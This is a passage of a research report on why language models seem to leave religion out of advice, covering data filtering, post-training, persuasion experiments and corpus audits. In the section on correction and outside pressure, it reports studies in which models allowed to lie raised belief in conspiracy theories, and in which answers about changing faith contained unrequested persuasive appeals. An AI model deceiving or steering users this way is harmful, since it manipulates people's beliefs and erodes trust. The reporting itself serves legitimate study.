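The second evaluation comes from Gloo, a technology company that works with churches. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with 807 questions on seven areas of life, from finances to faith. Contributors at the WinShape Foundation and the Bible publisher Biblica helped Gloo's researchers. Language models acting as experts graded the answers, first by general criteria and then by Christian ones. Under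 the Christian criteria, scores fell by about 17 points out of 100 overall and by 31 points on faith. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) found that the pattern still held in June.

That drop reflects the difference between two sets of criteria as much as any failing in the models. The Christian criteria reward biblical grounding, so a neutral answer must lose points, as it probably would under Muslim or humanist criteria. Skytland and colleagues attribute the drop to training objectives that put broad acceptability ahead of deep moral reasoning, but they compared finished models, so their test cannot show what caused it.

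Naming a faith may help some users less than others. *JaleesBench* (2026), which tests whether models make good spiritual company for Muslims, reports results from an earlier evaluation covering seven schools of Islamic law. The best model answered only 68% of questions correctly and made things up in 21% of cases. Legal reasoning is harder than Bible trivia, so the scores are not a fair comparison of the two religions, but they do show that a Muslim who asks for a ruling can get a confident answer that is wrong.

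### Why a shortage of text is a poor explanation

Religion's share of the corpus rises under the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and models answer questions about the Bible well, which suggests that filters have not stripped religion out of the training data. This is not proof, because the filters behind the leading commercial models are secret. But if a model's answers include Christian teaching on adultery only when the user asks for it, missing information does not explain why the other answers leave it out.

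The conversion results support the same conclusion. Jehovah's Witnesses are prolific publishers, yet every model disfavours them. Sikhs and Bahá'ís almost certainly publish far less in English, yet they rank near the top. Wingate guesses that the web holds a lot of hostile commentary about Jehovah's Witnesses, that it entered the training data, and that no developer ever checked for its effect. If that is right, a model's treatment of a group depends on who wrote about the group and in what tone, not on how much they wrote.

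A filter could still affect that balance. An educational-value classifier might keep a critical history of the movement and drop both a member's diary and a former member's angry blog post. Without counting documents, it is impossible to tell whether the remaining text would be kinder or harsher to the movement.

### The kind of religious text that survives

Filtering could also lead models to leave religion out of everyday advice, even with no shortage of religious text, if it keeps the wrong kind. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, seems to favour religious reference writing over religious blogs. Blogs and forum posts include personal accounts, such as a widow describing how she rang her priest at midnight, while reference articles explain things like what Lent is. A model that learned about religion mainly from reference works might treat it as a subject to explain rather than something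 people turn to in trouble.

Wingate suggested in the interview that models may not treat religion as a practical tool for solving everyday problems, and this account would explain why. It also fits the contrast between models' good knowledge of the Bible and how little they mention religion when giving advice.

The sheer quantity of text counts against it. If the full FineWeb-Edu corpus had the same proportions as the WebOrganizer selection, its 1.3 trillion tokens would include

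1.3 trillion × 8.1% × 16.2% ≈ 17 billion tokens

of religious blogs, or about 170,000 books' worth. The figure is rough, but no plausible correction would leave a model unaware that bereaved people pray. Filtering might make a model less inclined to mention prayer, and later training could easily strengthen or reverse an inclination of that kind.

DCLM's classifier keeps more blogs and forum threads than FineWeb-Edu's, so models trained on the two selections make a natural comparison. If the kind of text in the training data affects a model's advice, the models trained on DCLM's selection should recommend clergy and prayer more often, but nobody appears to have checked this.

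### Post-training

During post-training, a model first learns to imitate example answers, usually a mixture of human and machine-written ones. If the examples tell grieving people to see friends and a therapist, the model will tend to do the same. Developers then often train it further on comparisons in which people, or other models, pick the better of two answers. A slight dislike of religious references among those raters could have a surprisingly large effect. In the standard theory of this kind of training,

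odds of mentioning religion afterwards = odds before × exp(*d*/β),

where *d* is the difference in reward between an answer that mentions religion and one that does not, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point.

Suppose a model mentions religion in 40% of its answers to questions about grief, and raters prefer the answer with the mention 45% of the time. Under the usual model of preferences, *d* is ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.2. With β at 0.1, the odds of a mention fall to about an eighth of what they were, and the model then mentions religion in about 8% of answers. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general effect in which nearly evenly divided raters can produce a model that rarely mentions religion.

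*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of base and post-trained models. It introduced OpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and compared models' answers with those of different groups of Americans. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic respondents. The answers of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback had shifted towards those of respondents who were liberal, well educated, better off or had no religion. This shift is what one would expect if post-training explains the silence. But the test covered opinions on public issues, not personal advice, and the models date from before ChatGPT.

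Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that 66% of GPT-3's completions of a prompt about Muslims involved violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religious groups. GPT-3 was a base model, so this association came from its pretraining text. According to Wingate, companies then worked to remove hostility towards Muslims and Jews, and current models are much more generous to all religions. Post-training can evidently change how a model treats a faith, at least on the surface, but later research still found violent associations with common Muslim names in models that no longer produced openly hostile answers.

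*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and found that training on example answers largely set the values they expressed, while later training on preferences rarely changed them. If this holds for religion, the example answers are a likelier source of the silence than the raters. Pretraining still matters. *Alignment Pretraining*, the study that removed negative portrayals of AI from the training data, found that such text continued to influence models after post-training, though less strongly.

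Israelsen and colleagues suppose that post-training plays a crucial role, because they doubt that pretraining text alone could make models differ as much as they do. In their data, the faiths involved explain 30.2% of the variation in scores, which model answered explains 14.8%, and differences in how particular models treat particular faiths explain another 21.1%.

Differences between models could come from either post-training or filtering, because developers also filter their pretraining data differently. A model trained without most blogs might well treat Buddhism differently from one trained with them, even before post-training. The patterns that all 20 models share, such as the bias against Jehovah's Witnesses, are best explained by something the developers have in common, and the obvious candidate is their use of web text.

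Grok's higher score on the omission test is just as ambiguous. In the paper, Wingate and colleagues suggest that Grok learned from posts on X, where people often argue about religion. In the interview, Wingate thought it more likely that all the companies had used much the same pretraining text and that Grok differed in post-training, but added that the higher score might be chance. Wingate also said that Chinese and open-weight models behaved a little more like Grok. Their developers differ from the American companies in data, filters and post-training, so this similarity doesn't show which of these explains Grok's score.

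### Developers' guidelines

Models may leave religion out because their developers want them to. A company with users of every faith and none has good reason to avoid seeming preachy. The interviewer for Sinai and Synapses described the likely reasoning as letting all the religions cancel out, and answering from a particular faith only once a user mentions it.

The published guidelines only partly support this. Wingate and colleagues read OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, and found almost no mentions of religion in either. They conclude that the omission is probably accidental, and they would prefer an explicit policy, even one they disagreed with. But a rule can affect how models treat religion without mentioning it. CEFE-AI (2026) quotes the December 2025 Model Spec, which gives an assistant's goal as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". Someone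 writing example answers with that principle in mind might well leave out prayer but feel no need to leave out therapy.

OpenAI has since been more explicit. In the analysis that The Christian Post describes, its researchers wrote that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth" or replace spiritual guidance, and that it should strengthen people's ties to religious institutions. This neutrality is a reason for a model to avoid preaching, but the model can still suggest talking to "a friend, a counsellor or someone from your religious community" without taking a position on whether a religion is true.

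A policy of neutrality would not produce the conversion results either. A model that followed one faithfully would respond in much the same way to someone converting to Catholicism and someone becoming a Jehovah's Witness, apart from real differences in what the two faiths require of their members. The guidelines may well contribute to the silence, but the uneven treatment looks more like an oversight by developers.

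### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out whether filtering matters, researchers would have to vary the filter and the post-training separately. They could start from a single crawl and train base models of the same size on the same number of tokens from three corpora:

- a random draw from the crawl
- the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores highest
- a selection with the same share of religion as FineWeb-Edu's, but with the religious part drawn from believers' own blogs, sermons and testimony

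They would then post-train three copies of each base model, each on a different set of example answers. The first set would be a standard public one. In the second, some answers would mention clergy, prayer or a religious community where a thoughtful person might. The third would contain answers revised to follow a written rule against raising religion first. The nine post-trained models and the three base models would all answer the full pool of 343 questions and the conversion requests.

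A base model continues text instead of reliably answering questions, so the researchers would test it differently. They could give it the opening of an advice column's reply to a grieving reader, sample many continuations, and count how often "pastor" or "imam" appears compared with "therapist".

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The kind of religious text kept | The base model trained on believers' writing mentions religion more than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection, and the gap survives identical post-training |
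| Unplanned effects of post-training | The base models differ little, and all of them mention religion less after training on the standard answers |
| Deliberate neutrality | The standard answers make little difference, and the rate falls only with the answers written to follow the rule |

More than one of these could be true. A filter might lower the rate by a few points and post-training by many more, and the design would measure the size of each effect.

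The test would need more questions. If a model mentions religion in 8% of its answers, 343 questions can reliably distinguish it from another model only if the two differ by about 4 percentage points. With 5,000 questions, a difference of about 1 point would be enough. The questions could come from WildChat, as long as they weren't chosen because models had failed on them.

A much cheaper test could give part of the answer. Olmo 3's developers have released versions of the model from after pretraining and after each stage of post-training, along with its data. Putting the AllFaith questions to each version would show whether the references to religion were ever there and, if so, at which stage they disappear.

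## Can models persuade people whose writing was filtered out?

Chatbots can talk some people out of beliefs that most institutions reject. In experiments published since 2024, a conversation of a few minutes lowered participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by roughly 11 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need to be trained on a community's own writing to change its members' minds. Training on that writing might still make the model more persuasive to them, but nobody appears to have tested this. There is little evidence either way for religious and rural audiences.

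### The hypothesis

Persuading people usually requires knowing why they believe what they do, what words they use and whom they trust. A model that learned about a church mostly from encyclopaedias and newspapers might get all of this wrong. Suppose someone asks it to write a message encouraging flu vaccination in a congregation that prays for the sick. It might answer an objection that nobody there holds, use a phrase such as "faith healers" that members find insulting, and quote a national health agency when they would rather listen to a nurse in their own congregation.

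The hypothesis holds only if filtering makes the model misjudge the community and that misjudgement makes its arguments less persuasive. Most of the available research is about what makes a model's arguments persuasive, and its participants were people who believe in conspiracy theories.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the first of two experiments, a random 60% then had three rounds of conversation in which the model argued against the theory, while the rest discussed a neutral topic with it. The model received the participant's explanation and rating before the conversation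 began. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement again.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group, who argued with the model, than in the control group. Of the treatment group, 27.4% ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Two months later, the treatment group's belief had not significantly recovered. Even if everyone who missed the follow-ups had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. In the second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points more in the treatment group than in the control group.

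Committed believers also shifted their views, though the evidence is weaker for the most committed. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was 5.8 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 11 points. The effect was 9.1 points among people who believed nearly all of 15 other well-known conspiracy theories.

These figures predate a correction. *Science* issued an expression of concern after the researchers reported that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that their public dataset contained stray rows (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 include 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper, and the reported reduction is still about 20% of initial belief. The political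 scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that his group had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

### Facts, rapport and values

The same three researchers later studied why the conversations work. For *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), they ran two experiments with 2,193 believers, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

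| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants told that the model would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
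| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence clearly did worse than the standard conversation. There, the model told stories and appealed to sympathy for people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief fell more in conversations with more facts and sources, while more rapport made no difference. The first experiment could have missed differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so rapport or a neutral tone might still help a little.

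Supplying facts also helped more than tailoring the argument to the listener on ordinary political questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Giving it information about the listener added only 0.4 points. Telling it to recast the argument around the listener's moral values made it less persuasive than the plain instruction. The effects faded more than they had in the conspiracy experiments, with 36% to 42% remaining after a month.

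Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested two kinds of argument on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. One kind was tailored to participants' values and the other to their information. Both reduced the belief, with no significant difference between them, and it fell most among those who held it most strongly.

If facts matter this much and appeals to values so little, misjudging a community's values may not make a model much less persuasive. However, the participants in the conspiracy experiments had told the model in their own words what they believed and why, which gave it knowledge that a filter might have removed. Even the single message in *Just the Facts* was a reply to the participant's own account. A model that writes a leaflet for a whole congregation has no such account to work from, so misjudging its readers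 could weaken its message more.

The poor result for moral reframing is also ambiguous. Listeners may care little whether an argument is put in terms of their values. Alternatively, the models may have misjudged those values, as the hypothesis predicts, or given fewer facts to make room for them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, which favours the last explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

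### Why conspiracy theories are an easy case

A model can argue against a famous conspiracy theory using only what critics have written. In one conversation from *Just the Facts*, the model pointed out that a horizontal rod along the top edge held out the flag on the Moon. That fact appears on many pages that rebut the theory that the Moon landings were faked, so a model could learn it without training on anything by a believer.

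Conspiracy believers' own pages may have been in the training data. The reconstruction of GPT-3's quality classifier scored unreliable news sites as highly as reliable ones, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it filtered the data for GPT-4 Turbo. Conspiracy believers may therefore not represent people whose writing was filtered out.

Many religious disagreements do not depend on facts that an outsider can look up. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, refuse blood transfusions because of how they read certain passages of scripture, so survival statistics do not address their reason for refusing. Someone hoping to change a member's mind would have to discuss those passages as members do, and a model trained mostly on outsiders' accounts might do this badly.

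None of these experiments varied the filter. Comparing finished models would not isolate the filter's effect, because post-training also changes persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two releases of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size and differed only in post-training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, about twice the gain they predict from training a model with ten times the computing power.

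A proper test would need models trained on differently filtered text and then post-trained identically. Half the participants could explain their reasons to the model before it replied, and half could receive a message written without that information. If missing community text matters, the difference between the models should be larger in the second half. The experiment would have to be big. Judging by its margin of error, individual changes in belief in the first standard group of *Just the Facts* had a standard deviation of about 21 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference,

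people needed per model ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 21² / 2² ≈ 1,700.

Each half would need that many, and comparing the size of the difference between the two halves would take more people still.

Volunteers for online studies may also differ from the people the hypothesis is about. Participants did not know in advance that the studies concerned conspiracy theories, which reduces the problem, but anyone who avoids AI on principle could leave. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that each additional point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 2 points more persuasion. The effect was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average). This suggests that models can persuade mild sceptics, but it is little evidence about a community that rejects the technology altogether.

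### Religious and rural audiences

More religious participants did not respond significantly less in either the 2024 or the 2026 conspiracy studies, but the 2026 estimate is imprecise. The effect was 0.9 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in religiosity, with a margin of error from 3.9 points smaller to 2.0 points larger. Two people two standard deviations apart in religiosity could therefore differ by nearly 8 points, more than half the average effect. The samples were also less religious than the country, with 45% of participants identifying as Christian compared with 62% of American adults.

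Even a precise result would have limited relevance, because these participants were discussing conspiracy theories. A devout Baptist who changes their mind about the Moon landing might respond differently to an argument about vaccination or creation. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* is closer to the topic of religion. It reports that fact-based conversations durably reduced belief in these theories and made participants more favourable towards Jews. But it concerns beliefs about a religious group, so it does not show how well a model persuades the group's own members.

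It is hard to find published experiments in which a model presents vaccines or climate change to believers in religious terms. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible. Doubters may be harder to persuade, but Wang's abstract gives no separate results for religious or rural people. The conspiracy studies checked whether age, education and political party affected the results, but report no comparison of rural and urban participants. The hypothesis seems untested for both religious and rural audiences.

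Religious people could even be easier to persuade. *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) argues that religion can encourage humility, openness to wisdom and a readiness to see minds in things, all of which might make some believers receptive to a chatbot's guidance. If so, a model could persuade them even if it understood their faith poorly.

### Do models know how believers think?

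There is some direct evidence that models misjudge whom people trust on spiritual matters. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, used data from an earlier study in which people in 24 countries rated the credibility of obscure New Age statements on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.3 when a statement was attributed to a scientist and 3.7 when it was attributed to a spiritual leader. Guan gave six models the profiles of 301 of these participants and asked the models to answer as those people. Four models rated the spiritual leader higher, and the other two rated both sources about the same.

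In another test, participants imagined a trusted expert who shared one of their beliefs but called the explanation for it "a mystery". Participants' confidence fell by 1.1 points out of seven for scientific beliefs and by 0.6 for religious ones. Models answering as the same people predicted the drop for scientific beliefs fairly well, at 1.0 to 1.6 points, but predicted almost no change for religious beliefs.

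The models seem to have treated faith as less open to ordinary doubt than it is, an error one might expect if they were trained on more writing about believers than by them. Guan did not test the cause, and post-training that makes models cautious about religion could have the same effect. The first test also used only two New Age statements, so its results may not apply to a bishop or an imam. Models misjudge people's reactions on secular subjects too. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared models with 391 people who read messages on topics such as weight-loss drugs, and found that the models overestimated how many would hold neutral positions.

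Existing religious benchmarks mostly don't measure how well a model understands believers. *JaleesBench* cites a 2025 test, IslamTrust, in which the best model agreed with consensus Sunni principles only 66.5% of the time. That test measures which positions a model takes, and a model could describe a principle perfectly without endorsing it. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark* has the same problem. Asked whether Jesus rose from the dead, DeepSeek R1 described the resurrection as foundational within Christianity, while a Llama model replied that there was limited empirical evidence for or against it. The first answer mainly describes the Christian view and the second assesses it, so they don't show which model understands Christians better. The omission test by Wingate and colleagues doesn't check whether answers describe a religion accurately.

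A better test would be whether members recognise the model's account of their own view, which the economist Bryan Caplan calls an "ideological Turing test". Members of a church could write paragraphs explaining why they baptise only adults, a model could write similar ones, and other members could guess which came from the church. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would guess correctly about half the time. With 400 independent guesses, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, so a score of 60% would show that members could tell the difference. Running the same test on models trained with different filters would directly measure the first step of the hypothesis.

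### Correction or outside pressure

Persuasion can help people who hold a false and dangerous belief. A parent who believes that bleach cures autism may know nobody with the patience or knowledge to answer every claim they have read. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims in the 2024 study true and none false. Telling participants about the model's aim did not detectably weaken its effect, so a health service could say openly what its chatbot was for and let people decide whether to use it.

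Models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. When allowed to lie, models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants whom the models steered towards a conspiracy theory rated them as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards, so users' approval is a poor safeguard. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened their arguments for conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to make them. Optimising models for persuasion may weaken that protection, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

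Instructing a model to be accurate helps little with beliefs that nobody can check. A model may reproduce the critics' case against a small faith in detail but few of the members' replies, if a filter discarded the pages that contained them. A member who argues with the model alone might then lose to arguments that a fellow believer could have answered, and neither the member nor the developer would know that a good answer existed. Persuasion also needn't be deliberate. Israelsen and colleagues found mild appeals to commitment or consistency in 23 of 28 sampled answers about changing faith, although the user had asked only for the model's thoughts.

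According to *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, some religious leaders fear that secular chatbots will weaken people's faith, and that people used to artificial comfort will cope less well with suffering and with one another. These leaders would object to a chatbot's influence even if every fact it gave were correct.

Persuasion is easiest to justify when the claim can be checked, the danger is serious and the person knows that the model's replies are meant to persuade. It is hardest to justify for creeds and rituals, because a developer has no authority to decide what a community's members should believe. Many conversations involve both kinds of question. A model can tell a Muslim parent whether a particular vaccine contains pork gelatine, but whether the parent may accept one that does is a religious question, and Muslim scholars have written about it at length.

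## Can a filter keep these communities without making the model worse?

A developer can probably keep more of these communities' writing without lowering a model's benchmark scores. The two most promising methods are to fix in advance how much text to take on each subject, and to use the classifier to remove the worst pages instead of picking the best. Neither method protects a community unless someone chooses to use it for that purpose, and nobody appears to have tested whether either one works for this.

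### A quota for each kind of page

A quality classifier usually applies one cutoff to the whole corpus, which removes most of the text on subjects whose pages score low. In their WebOrganizer experiments, Wettig and colleagues also tried a separate cutoff for each kind of page. They set how many tokens to take from each of the 576 combinations of topic and format, then used the classifier to select the highest-scoring pages within each one. A personal blog about religion was therefore ranked only against other personal blogs about religion.

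The quotas came from the mixture tuned to MMLU and HellaSwag. The religion column gives the planned share where there was a quota.

| Selection | Average benchmark score | Perplexity on ordinary web text | Religion's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 51.6 | 12.1 | 4.8% |
| Quotas, random pages within each | 54.6 | 12.6 | 3.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier alone | 54.2 | 14.7 | 8.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier with quotas | 56.2 | 13.8 | 3.2% |
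| DCLM classifier alone | 55.1 | 14.0 | 5.7% |
| DCLM classifier with quotas | 56.1 | 13.7 | 3.2% |

Quotas raised the average score for both classifiers and improved the models' fit to ordinary web text. Quotas filled with random pages, without a classifier, did slightly better than the FineWeb-Edu classifier alone. That is encouraging for amateur writers, because a random draw within a category does not favour polished pages.

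But these quotas cut religion's share to less than half of what the FineWeb-Edu classifier alone gave it, and they were even harder on some formats. Transcripts, which would include recorded sermons, got about 0.1% of the total. Wettig and colleagues multiplied the topic and format shares together, so the plan for religious transcripts was

30 billion × 3.2% × 0.1% ≈ 1 million tokens,

or about ten books. A random draw would contain roughly 36 million, if transcripts are as common in religion as elsewhere.

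A developer who wanted more sermons could raise the quota for religion. Restoring religion to its 4.8% share of the cleaned corpus would change only 1.6% of the training text, so any drop in benchmark scores would probably be small. The developer could also add a test written by members of the community to the benchmarks that set the quotas, because the best mixture depends heavily on the test. For Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the search for the best mixture greatly increased the share of entertainment pages, which it did for no other test.

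Quotas also depend on having the right categories. WebOrganizer puts farming under "Industrial", with mining and manufacturing, and has no category for rural life. A quota for religion would not stop one tradition from taking another's place, and the classifier would still determine which religious blogs to keep.

### Quotas in a recent corpus

*Olmo 3* describes a 6-trillion-token corpus built with quotas for 24 topics. Its developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, used the results to predict which mixture would do best on their tests, and limited how often any text could repeat. The mixture they chose for web text greatly increased the shares of science and software. It improved 41 of 54 test results in a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with the natural mixture. The training mix is public, so anyone can count how much religious text it contains.

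One approach is to repeat high-scoring pages and drop low-scoring ones within each topic. In one example, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. If the topic's token count stayed the same, copies of that top 5% would make up 35% of its tokens. This approach sets no quotas for format, so reference works could crowd out testimony within religion even if religion's total share stayed the same.

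### Removing the worst pages instead of choosing the best

In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Nait Saada and colleagues argue that quality classifiers help mainly by removing bad text rather than by finding text like the reference corpus. In one experiment, they used a classifier to find the fifth of a web crawl most like OpenOrca, the set of instructions and answers. This collection was large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it scored 50.1%. They then used the collection as the reference corpus for a second classifier and trained another model on the top 1% of pages that this classifier selected. That model scored higher, at 53.8%, although its training text only resembled the collection.

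The second selection was extremely strict, so this result explains why filters work without showing that mild ones are better. Stronger evidence for mild filtering comes from an experiment in which Nait Saada and colleagues sorted web pages into bands by score, trained a model on each band and tested it on the others. They call band A better than band B for training if

loss on B after training on A ≤ loss on B after training on B.

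By this measure, pages in the middle bands were better training data than those in the bottom 30% or the top 5%. A model trained on average pages predicted even the highest-scoring pages better than one trained on those pages, possibly because average pages are more varied. Many parish newsletters and farming blogs may well fall in the middle bands.

The paper therefore recommends using classifiers to remove bad text at scale rather than to select a tiny "golden" subset. A developer who needs 30 billion tokens from a corpus of 200 billion has to leave out 85% either way. Taking the top 15% excludes every middling page, whereas dropping the worst 30% and drawing at random from the rest gives each remaining page about a 21% chance of being included.

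It is uncertain whether keeping text from these communities makes a model worse. Stricter cutoffs generally raised benchmark scores in the paper's own tests, but when Longpre and colleagues tried two quality filters, the milder one led to better question answering.

### Computing power and the best cutoff

The best cutoff may also depend on how much computing power a developer has. The ICML paper has an appendix headed "Optimal thresholds vary with compute", but its text describes the results as relatively inconclusive. The best cutoff differed between runs, with no clear trend after accounting for random variation.

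*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* provides better evidence that developers with more computing power should filter less. A 15-million-parameter model did better with most of the filters tested than with no filter, however long it trained. A 1-billion-parameter model began to do better on unfiltered text than on text cleaned by RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass through a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. With a 10-billion-token sample, this took about ten passes.

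The paper extends that trend to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens and predicts that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training. It estimates that the largest current training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, or one two-thousandth as many. Developers therefore still have good reason to filter, but the case for very strict filters should weaken as training runs grow.

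Looser rules can work well as part of a larger redesign. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a 2-trillion-token English corpus made at the Chinese company Meituan. They dropped five common filtering rules, including one against pages made up mostly of bullet points, and relaxed three others. They exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules. This step kept 87.3% of pages, compared with 32.6% under the usual rules. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on the corpus averaged 48.1 on ten benchmarks, compared with 46.3 for those trained on DCLM, the best of the other corpora tested.

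Li and colleagues also changed how they removed duplicates and sampled pages, so the looser rules cannot explain all of the improvement. A classifier then rejected badly written, incoherent, incomplete or unsafe pages. They report that the classifier "barely affected" religion, but they give no figure, and religion is not among the 26 broad topics they list. Later steps favoured pages with educational and practical value, which could have undone some of the benefit to religious writing.

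Hymns and litanies, like equations, break rules designed for ordinary prose, so the exemption for mathematics could be a useful precedent. A developer could let pages of hymns and litanies skip the same rules and still use a classifier to remove spam.

### Texts that a community chooses

A community could also give a developer its own writing. A diocese might offer sermons and parish histories, and a farming county might offer decades of its local newspaper. This avoids the classifier, but such collections are small. If 1,000 books contain 100 million tokens, they would make up less than 0.002% of a 6-trillion-token corpus.

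The 1,000 books would make up a larger share of the data if they were used later in training. *Olmo 3* recommends saving small, valuable sources for a shorter second stage. Its own second stage used 100 billion tokens, so the books would be 0.1% of it, or 0.4% if each appeared four times.

Olmo 3's developers also have a way to test a new source with little compute. They continue training one copy of a model on an equal mixture of the source and web text, and another copy on web text alone, then compare the two. For a small collection, they can use a lower proportion. Testing both copies on benchmarks and on community writing held back from training would show both what the model loses and what it gains from the source.

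Who chooses the texts affects how well they represent a community. A church's head office would probably send catechisms and official statements, and might leave out lay members' doubts and dissent. A fringe movement with no central body might have nobody to choose for it.

Adding the collection to the classifier's reference corpus may help less than expected, because this kind of classifier also gives lower scores to kinds of page that are common on the web. Suppose parish newsletters make up 1% of the web, and the filter keeps only kinds of page that are at least ten times as common in the reference corpus as on the web. Newsletters would then have to make up at least 10% of the reference corpus to pass. The classifier would also favour the newsletters least like other web pages, which may not be the most typical newsletters.

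### Labels and post-training

A developer can keep the pages that a toxicity classifier flags and label them, as Meta did for Llama 3, then decide later how to use them. Experiments with 4chan posts suggest that training on some toxic text can make later corrections to the model work better. But if the developer trains the model to associate the label with bad writing, harmless pages about Muslims that were labelled by mistake could teach it to associate Muslims with abuse.

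Post-training is better at changing behaviour than at restoring knowledge. New example answers could teach a model to mention clergy where a thoughtful person might, or to treat people joining different faiths more evenly, but they could not easily supply thousands of local facts and turns of phrase that the model never learned. Developers would also have to check the model's answers with members of these communities, because a model can learn to sound respectful about a faith while still describing it wrongly.

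### Routine audits

Checking any of these choices requires regular counts of what a corpus contains. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) adds labels for region and cultural topic to FineWeb and FineWeb2, which together hold 30.9 billion documents. The region labels come from clues in web addresses, such as a country's domain ending, and cover 25.6% of the documents.

These labels are rough. Even the labels rated most reliable matched the region declared in the page's own code in only 41.4% of the cases tested. The labels also identify only countries, so they cannot distinguish a village from a capital city in the same country.

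For culture, Al Ghussin and colleagues grouped documents from each combination of language and region into topics, then assigned each topic to one of 14 categories, such as knowledge, values or social context. Religion is not one of the categories, and a topic called "Christian Religion", from American pages in English, went under general values. Human annotators often disagreed about the right category, and the automatic labels matched their agreed answer for only about a fifth of topics.

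The project's most useful lesson for small communities is that sampling can distort how much text a group appears to have. Earlier versions of the analysis used a reduced sample of FineWeb's English pages and seemed to show that the Caribbean had too little text in every category. The gap disappeared when the team counted the full corpus. An audit based on a sample could just as easily miss a small church's pages.

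FineWeb-CLaR describes the finished corpora, so it cannot show what the filters removed. CuraWeb's developers labelled pages before applying their rules and tracked topics through each later step. An audit of religion would need to do the same, with separate labels for each tradition and for whether a member or an outsider wrote the page. Members of each tradition should check a sample of the labels, and the auditors should publish how often people agreed.

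Automatic labels would struggle with very small faiths. If one page in 100,000 comes from a faith, and the software wrongly assigns one in 1,000 other pages to it, about 100 false matches will appear for every true one. A better starting point would be a directory of congregations with their websites and postal addresses, which would also show which ones are rural. To estimate a retention rate of about 25% to within 3 percentage points, an auditor would need

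1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.03² ≈ 800 pages,

drawn from many different sites before filtering. With public classifiers such as FineWeb-Edu's, this would be a cheap test. The auditors should publish totals only, since a list of pages written by converts or members of a persecuted sect could put people in danger.

### More spam and hate

Milder filters will let in more rubbish, but much of it seems to do large models little harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* added web pages with their words in random order to the training data. A model of 330 million parameters eventually did better with this text than without it, even when there was twice as much scrambled text as normal text. Quotas can also protect religious text while cutting spam to almost nothing. WebOrganizer's tuned mixture cut spam by that much.

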